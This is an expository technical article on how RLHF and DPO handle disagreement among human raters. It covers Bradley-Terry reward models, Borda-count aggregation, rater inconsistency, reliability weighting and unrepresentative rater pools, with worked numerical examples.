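# Aligning language models to raters who disagree: statistical efficiency, preference aggregation and unrepresentative rater pools

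## How language models learn from raters' comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no tendency to be helpful, and it will reproduce abuse or error as readily as good advice. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then have people compare the model's own answers and train it to give more of the kind they prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant technique for this purpose. A person who judges the answers is a rater, also called an "annotator" or "labeler" in the literature.

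*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes software agents that learned from a person's choices between pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, using labels bought from the data company Scale AI, and included the warning that the questions raters are asked often have no unambiguous right answer. Most later work copies the version in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, collected their rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts, and used them to train a model called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times its size. Human comparisons are still in use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference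 selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison label consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that offices change hands, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label doesn't record how strong that preference was or the reason for it, which might have been the correct name, the caution, or perhaps the length.

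Developers like comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Asking raters to rank several answers at once collects comparisons even faster. Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs.

No developer can ask a rater about every answer a model might ever give, so a second network stands in for the raters. This reward model is typically a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams:

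$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, 88% at 2 points and 95% at 3, so each further point raises the probability by less.

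Training looks for the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. In practice this means minimising the log loss, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a reward model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.69. Scoring A one point higher lowers the loss to 0.58, but scoring it two points higher raises the loss to 0.67, because the second point adds more loss for the 27 raters who chose B than it removes for the 73 who chose A. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the gap in scores predicts a win rate equal to the observed share. A reward model has to minimize the average loss over many thousands of pairs with one set of parameters, which also lets it score answers that no rater has seen.

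The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by their raters averaged zero.

### From a score to a policy

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy: for each prompt $x$ it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer. The next step changes those probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more common, while holding the model near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The developer maximises

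$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

on average over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved: for each answer take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers that the new policy gives. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without a penalty the policy could wander off to strange answers that the reward model scores highly and no person would like, since the reward model is accurate only near the answers in its training data. It might also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer per prompt.

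This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of the scaled reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by one point, the better answer ends up with 73% of the probability when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of about 22,000, which leaves the other answer with almost no probability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a mistake in the scores that looks minor can therefore become large once a policy optimises against them. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one, so in their notation a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.) The result also depends on the starting probabilities.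 If the original model gave one answer 1% of the time and its rival 99%, a one-point advantage with $\beta = 1$ raises the first answer's probability only to 2.7%.

Nobody can evaluate the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers have mostly approximated it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy in small steps. PPO works, but it takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune.

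### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from that of another. The gap that remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the log loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

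$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)}\right), \qquad g(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $g(y)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of answer $y$, and the answer's implicit score now depends on this factor. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the odds of the model giving the preferred answer rather than the other have quadrupled. With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives a score gap of 0.14 and a predicted win rate of 53%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly when the implicit scores rank the pair in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

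DPO has since become a standard tool, but using it does not always mean training on human preferences. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports a final stage of online DPO, in which a reward model scores the model's own fresh answers, meant to bring the model closer to user preferences. *Olmo 3* (2025) instead used DPO to improve reasoning, with pairs chosen for a clear difference in quality. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), some of Olmo 3's pairs matched a large model's answer with a tiny model's, and GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs. When DPO does use human preferences, it rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption as a separate reward model, and disagreement among raters causes the same problems for both.

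### One utility function or many

The score $r(x,y)$ has no index for the person because the standard account assumes that all raters share one utility function, which gives each answer a number for how strongly a person values it. A rater perceives each answer's utility plus some random noise, and picks the answer that seems higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) set this out formally in *The Sign Estimator*. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices obey the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Under this account, "annotators are interchangeable", as Halpern and colleagues put it, and any disagreement between them is due to noise.

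The assumption that raters share the same preferences and differ only by random error is a fair approximation when they judge an answer naming South Africa's president. It is much less plausible when they judge how blunt a piece of criticism should be, or whether a reply to a political question should take a side. The raters of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is consistent with either random error or real differences in preference. Agreement would be about that high if identical raters each picked the better answer 84% of the time, or if raters made no errors but a fixed 84% of them preferred one answer and 16% the other.

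Now let each person $i$ have a utility function $u_i$. The population win rate of answer A over answer B, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers A, becomes an average over different people:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sigma\big(u_i(A) - u_i(B)\big)\Big]$$

Heterogeneity means stable differences of this kind between people, as opposed to error. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) simplify the mathematics by sorting people into types, which are groups whose members share one utility function. For example, one type might want short summaries and another long ones. Both Aouad and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues set average utility as the training target. This is the mean, over the population, of each person's utility for an answer. It assumes that everyone's utilities are on a common scale, so one person's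 strong preference can outweigh the weak preferences of several others.

A population's win rate can differ from the one its average utility gap predicts. Suppose half the population values A three points above B and the other half values it one point below. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two halves choose A 95% and 27% of the time, so the population win rate is 61%. But the average gap is one point, for which the formula gives 73%. The formula's curve flattens toward its ends, so strong preferences change the win rate less than in proportion to their size.

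With three answers, a single set of scores may not fit the raters' combined win rates. Suppose half the raters value B and C equally and A four points above both, while the other half value A and B equally and both four points above C. Then A beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C 74% of the time. Scores that match both rates imply that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true rate is 98%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Training still produces scores, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the answers it is compared with in the data.

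### Who the raters stand for

The rater pool is the set of people whose judgements a developer collected. The target population is the set of people whose preferences the model is meant to serve. For InstructGPT, the pool was about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, while the model's users were OpenAI's customers and those customers' own users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this difference, writing that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people". They also found that reward models trained on data from four fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters in the training data. This is good evidence that the model had not merely picked up the quirks of a few individuals, but weak evidence about the wider public, because everyone in the test had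 come through the same hiring process.

Coyne argues that whether the difference matters depends on what the raters are for. If they only apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time for, they need to predict the designers' answers well, and disagreement among them is noise. If they supply evidence about facts, expertise matters. They must be representative if they serve as a sample of a community's views, or if their choices carry authority because they represent the people affected. In those last two roles, disagreement among raters is part of the result.

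Some statistical terms help in judging what can be learned from a pool of raters. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Standing two people back to back shows the difference between their heights but not either height. Similarly, comparisons identify the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores but not their absolute level. An estimator, a method for computing an estimate from data, is consistent if it converges to the intended target as the data grow. For example, the share of "yes" answers in a random poll of a country is a consistent estimator of the country's share, but the same calculation on a poll of one office converges to that office's share instead.

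An estimator is more statistically efficient if it needs less data to reach a given accuracy. If the true win rate is 73%, one label from each of 100 randomly drawn people gives an estimate with a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 people. An estimator that achieved the halved error with 200 people would be twice as efficient. The choice of pairs also affects how much data is needed. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons with nearly certain outcomes carry little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label on a pair that splits raters 95 to 5 contributes about a fifth as much to estimating the score gap as a label on a pair that splits them evenly.

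Three kinds of error can make a trained model depart from the average utility of its target population. Suppose a company uses raters to decide whether its assistant should write long or short answers. Sampling noise comes from having finitely many labels, so with twenty raters the result may be due to chance. Aggregation bias is the gap between average utility and what the rule for combining raters yields, even when everyone is equally likely to be asked. For example, a majority vote may favour short answers although a minority strongly prefers long ones. Composition bias arises because the rater pool differs from the target population, as when contractors paid by the task prefer short answers because they are quicker to read. A million more labels from the same pool of contractors would remove the sampling noise but not the other two errors.

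## Telling differences of taste from error and unstable answers

Raters can choose different answers for at least four reasons, and only one of these, a difference of taste, is a lasting difference in what they value. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of answers. The question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Some people want all the considerations and others want a quick reply, and they would probably choose the same way next week.

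A rater can also make a careless error, by skimming an answer or clicking the wrong button. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater in the PRISM dataset who twice scored an answer that only echoed the user's message. The rater gave it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other, and most likely gave the 47 without reading the answer properly.

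Raters sometimes disagree because they read the instructions differently. When a developer asks for the more "helpful" answer, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Even raters with identical tastes could disagree this way, and they would keep disagreeing until the developer rewrote the question.

The last possibility is that a rater had no view before being asked and made one up on the spot. Another PRISM rater saw the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Survey researchers have known about such answers since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost unrelated replies. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these "non-attitudes" from "constructed preferences", which rest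 on real considerations that a rater weighs differently at different times. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines, while signal comes from personal beliefs and experience. Constructed preferences, which raters form as they answer, fit neither category well because the rater draws on personal beliefs, but on different ones each time.

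Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which causes of disagreement are common. Leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from Nvidia. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted what might have caused each disagreement, allowing several causes per pair. They listed length as a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and factual mistakes and broken output as a factor in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects taste. That is plausible, but they judged the answers, not the raters. When two answers differ greatly in length, raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because a bored rater clicked on either one.

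### What one label leaves open

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual practice is to collect one choice from one rater for each pair of answers. Suppose a developer instead asks 1,000 randomly drawn people about one pair, and 70% prefer answer A. As with the agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters, the cause could be fixed tastes (70% of people always prefer A) or wavering (everyone picks A 70% of the time).

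*Judging with Confidence* (2025) formalizes this. Let $p_h$ be the probability that rater $h$ picks A. If each randomly drawn rater gives one label, the labels can be used to estimate only the average of these probabilities, $p^* = \mathbb{E}_h[p_h]$. Adding raters makes this estimate more precise, but the spread of the individual probabilities is still not identifiable in the sense of the previous section.

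A second label from the same rater on the same pair makes it identifiable. If the two labels are independent given the rater's $p_h$, then

$$P(\text{same rater agrees}) - P(\text{two raters agree}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_h(p_h)$$

In the example, two different raters agree 58% of the time under either explanation. If tastes are fixed, a rater who sees the pair again always repeats the first choice. If everyone is wavering, raters agree with themselves only 58% of the time, no more than they agree with strangers. (A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it for that reason, so the developer needs to leave some time or many other items in between.)

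Having several raters label the same pair shows whether it is contested, and collecting many labels from one rater may show a pattern, such as always picking the shorter answer. But asking a rater to label the same pair again can't separate taste from a different reading of the instructions, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will do so both times.

| Cause of disagreement | Same rater, same pair, later | Further evidence |
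|---|---|---|
| Differing tastes | Same choice | The split remains when the instructions are clear |
| Differing readings | Same choice | The split narrows when the instructions are clear |
| Careless error | Often a different choice | The rater also fails items with an obvious answer |
| Made-up answer | Often a different choice | An attentive rater's choice changes with wording or order |

### How often raters contradict themselves

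Few preference datasets include repeat judgements of the same pair by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set, from people who compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Ignoring ties, the rate would be 68% if each rater had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time on each occasion. Ten people are too few to settle the rate, but one would expect their preferences to be fairly firm because they were judging answers to their own questions.

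Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 50 raters for choice blindness, a failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. Raters picked the better of two answers, then gave their reasons on a separate page. On four trials each, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Raters missed 91% of the swaps and often praised details of the rejected answer. This is good evidence that people make up reasons afterwards, but weaker evidence that their choices are arbitrary, because a person could fail to recognise a paragraph of unfamiliar text and still make the same choice again if shown both answers.

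Unstable labels are also hard to spot in a trained reward model. Wu trained reward models after randomly reversing a known share of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for that model and 33% for a larger one. Random reversals pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps but leaves most answers in the same order.

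Reversing every label on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage. Wu takes this as a warning, since people are most likely to waver on close pairs. But a wavering rater picks each side about equally often, so reversing every close pair overstates the harm.

Random wavering in raters' answers averages out over enough labels, but a shift that many raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain at work could push many raters' choices in the same direction, perhaps towards more emotionally validating answers. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no data yet.

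### Does removing inconsistent raters remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction on a larger scale, in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They searched for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector representing its meaning, and counted two prompts as similar if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical prompts score 1). They counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of such differences.

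By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. It seems to come from a much larger pool in an appendix, where 55% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent. PRISM raters often scored several models' replies to one prompt, and the larger pool probably consists mostly of such pairs. A person who gives one model's answer 90 and another's 40 isn't contradicting themselves. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 44 involved the same prompt, answer and model.

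The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differ in seriousness. In one of those four, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps. The best evidence comes from the three pairs they judged equivalent, where a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

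They then tested how the training signal changes if a developer leaves out inconsistent raters. They gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score, split the raters at the median, and drew groups of five to vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Leaving out the more inconsistent half changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated the prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average.

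The inconsistency score is the variance of a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of a random batch of that rater's scores. It does not measure whether the rater would give the same scores again, so it does not by itself justify filtering. Suppose Ana gives every prompt about privacy 80, while Ben gives 10 to the question about recording grades and 90 to a request for a named pupil's address. Ben will tend to look less consistent than Ana because his scores vary more within the theme, although he may be paying attention to each prompt and would give the same scores again.

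Filtering raters at the median consistency score drops half the pool, and that half tends to consider the prompts less harmful. Age, income, politics and the other traits in the data barely predicted the score, so a demographic check on the remaining raters would not reveal that this opinion had become less common. Some of the label changes may not be due to consistency, since an appendix reports that 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

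Removing raters who really do waver can still distort the data. Suppose 60 people always choose A over B and 40 choose at random. A's win rate is 80%, but it rises to 100% if the 40 are removed. If those 40 are indifferent, average utility should include their indifference, and the filtered data exaggerate the population's overall preference for A. If they were careless, they may have had strong preferences that their labels failed to record, and dropping the labels makes more sense. Coyne adds that checks of agreement between raters are inappropriate when the pool is meant to represent a population.

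Some differences between raters can be corrected by adjusting their scores. One person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80, but training on pooled scores treats the gap as a difference in quality. To avoid discarding any raters, *PEBS* (2026) proposes estimating how far each rater's use of the scale is shifted or stretched, and pulling uncertain estimates towards the pool's average.

### Predicting a spread of scores

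A developer who can't tell why raters disagree can at least train a reward model to predict where they will. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced an early method for this. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". In their example, high-school students rate an assistant for college admissions. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly. The students' income influences the labels, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. An ordinary reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, which favours leaving the grants out.

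Hidden context covers who the rater is, which instructions the rater had, and random error, which Siththaranjan and colleagues treat as another unobserved influence.

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score for answer $a$ with a distribution of scores. In the simplest version this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, and the network outputs both. When a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

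$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for $a$ exceeds a score drawn independently for $b$. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer $a$. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%.

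A single pair can't show whether a near-even split comes from close means or wide spreads, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves the prediction unchanged. The model has to learn the difference from many comparisons. An answer that divides people will fairly often beat much better answers and lose to much worse ones, a pattern that fits a high standard deviation.

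To summarise how much hidden context matters in a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The measure, $r^2$, is the variation between answers' average scores divided by the sum of that variation and the average spread within a single answer's scores. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons asked raters for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. With the mean-and-variance loss, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 on the combined data, where the model's input didn't show which question the rater had answered. They also showed that scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution can make a reward model less likely to favour harmful answers.

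The fall in $r^2$ shows that the method can detect a strong conflict the researchers already knew about. The level of $r^2$ is less informative, because a second version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data. A low $r^2$ also doesn't show whether raters differ in taste or make careless errors, because both widen the spread.

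Zhang and colleagues later tested the 2023 loss on ordinary disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured how often a model rated a strongly contested pair of answers as more contested than a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 50%. Bradley-Terry models scored 44% to 49%, and models trained with the 2023 loss scored 55% and 57%. But the models trained with the 2023 loss predicted which answer raters preferred only 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for the Bradley-Terry models.

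One weakness is the assumption that the two answers' scores are drawn independently. A person who dislikes long answers will dislike both answers in a pair of long ones, so the scores should move together. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, and also used raters' reports of ties and of strong or slight preferences. Their version found contested pairs 62% and 58% of the time, modestly better than guessing, and predicted choices no less well.

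### Weighting raters by reliability

Other researchers keep a single score but give some labels more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has one true but unobserved preference. They estimate it with a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The procedure starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair and estimates how often each rater reports it correctly. It then revises the guesses, relying more on the accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. A rater's reliability is their average rate of correct reports.

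The reliabilities then determine how much each pair counts in DPO training. Let $H$ be the entropy, in bits, of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 when it is evenly split. In its basic form the pair's weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\tanh(1-H)\big)$$

so an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous one 0.88. On MultiPref, this raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 model on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%.

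Suppose every pair of answers differs only in length, 70% of raters always prefer the shorter answer, a consistent minority of 30% always prefers the longer one, and nobody makes an error. Starting from the majority vote, the method settles on the shorter answer as the true preference for every pair. Leaving ties aside, it gives raters in the majority a reliability of 1 and those in the minority a reliability of 0. The weighted vote becomes unanimous, and each pair's weight rises from 0.56, its value if all votes counted equally, to 0.88. The minority's votes count as evidence for the shorter answer because the method treats these raters as wrong every time.

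Raters in a real minority disagree with the majority on some questions but not others. Suppose half the pairs depend on facts, on which everyone agrees, and the other half depend on length, where most raters prefer the shorter answer. A rater who prefers long answers then matches the estimated truth half the time and gets a reliability of 0.5, the same as a rater who clicks at random. A reliability model treats dissent as error whenever it allows only one true preference per pair and scores raters by how often they match it.

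Huang and colleagues say that by "true preference" they don't mean a single correct answer, and their procedure does not always side with the majority. In MultiPref it raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, and they leave ties out of training. This protects the model from some doubtful labels, but it also removes pairs on which people have real and opposing tastes. The benchmark gains don't show whether the procedure separates error from taste either. Zhang and colleagues found that the language model that judges Arena-Hard picks a winner on 74% of pairs where people disagree, about as often as on pairs where they agree, so a model can score well there by pleasing the majority.

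The same ambiguity affects related methods. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates reliabilities for MultiPref's 227 raters and treats the tail of raters with low estimates as noisy. Huang and colleagues found a similar tail, and traced it mainly to raters who had labelled very few pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and a lower weight reverses it, so a dissenter's label could train the model towards the answer the dissenter rejected.

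Agreement among raters can distinguish minority tastes from random clicking, because people who share a minority taste agree with one another and random clickers do not. *NUTMEG* (2025) builds on this kind of pattern, using each rater's group membership to reduce the influence of careless labels while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. The method works only as well as the groups match the raters' tastes, since someone who disagrees with the rest of their group can still look unreliable.

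Asking raters to label some items twice can help distinguish taste from error without dividing the raters into groups. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that scores raters on their agreement with others and with their own earlier labels, using weights the developer chooses. If only self-agreement counts, a rater who consistently disagrees with the others scores 100%, while one who clicks at random scores about 50%. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer would also score 100%, unless the developer swaps the order of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost of labelling, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, an estimate of 80% self-agreement has a typical error of nine percentage points, which is precise enough to recognise someone who clicks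 at random but too rough to rank careful raters.

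## What one reward model learns from raters who disagree

With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, even when no set of scores fits the raters' combined win rates. Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the largest possible total gives its average win rate against the others.

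### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt. The developer draws two answers independently from a distribution $D$, asks a random member of the population to choose between them, and repeats this without limit. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the population win rate of answer $y$ over answer $z$. Up to a constant factor, the training loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\Big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\Big]$$

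To find the minimum, consider a small change in the score of one answer, $y$. Suppose the current scores give $y$ a probability $\sigma$ of beating $z$. Each win over $z$ pulls the score of $y$ up with strength $1-\sigma$, and each defeat pushes it down with strength $\sigma$. Since $y$ wins a share $P$ of these comparisons, the net pull is $P(1-\sigma) - (1-P)\sigma$, which simplifies to $P - \sigma$. The derivative of the loss is the average of this over all opponents, with the sign reversed and multiplied by how often $y$ appears:

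$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero for every answer. Writing $r^*$ for the fitted scores and $B(y)$ for the Borda count of $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = B(y)$$

So the fit matches each answer's average win rate exactly, even when it gets the individual pairs wrong. In the earlier example with three answers, A beat B 74% of the time and C 98% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 79% and 93%, which gives the same average of 86%.

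The ranking follows from the left-hand side. Define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$, the average win rate that the fit predicts for an answer with score $t$. This function is the same for every answer, and it is strictly increasing because $\sigma$ is. Since $B(y) = f(r^*(y))$, one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

If some answer wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum, because raising that answer's score always lowers the loss a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on squared scores. This adds a term proportional to $r^*(y)$ to the right side of $B(y) = f(r^*(y))$. The right side still rises with the score, so the scores still rank answers in the same order as $B(y)$.

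The proof requires every answer to be compared with the same mix of other answers. If one answer were compared mostly with weak ones, the fitted model would still match its average win rate, but the answer's score would be adjusted for the weak competition, much as a chess rating is. Ranking answers by score could then give a different order from ranking them by raw win rate.

Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on average win rates back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on rating players in a tournament. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the choices really followed the Bradley-Terry formula. Lowell Anderson and colleagues connected Zermelo's ratings with Borda's voting rule in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF.

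DPO has the same property, which Shirali and colleagues show by repeating the derivation with DPO's implicit score in place of $r(y)$. With unlimited data, DPO multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that is larger for answers with higher Borda counts. The final probabilities may be ordered differently, because they also depend on the starting model.

### How a second choice can win

Shirali and colleagues use summaries of different lengths to show how Borda count can differ from average utility. Their example has three equally common types of rater. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

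| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The Borda counts come from the Bradley-Terry formula. For types A and C, a medium summary has a utility 1 higher than a short one, so medium wins 73% of the time. For type B, its utility is 3 lower, so it wins only 5% of the time. Averaged over the three types, medium beats short 50.3% of the time. By symmetry, medium also beats long 50.3% of the time, while short and long split evenly. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count and the lowest average utility.

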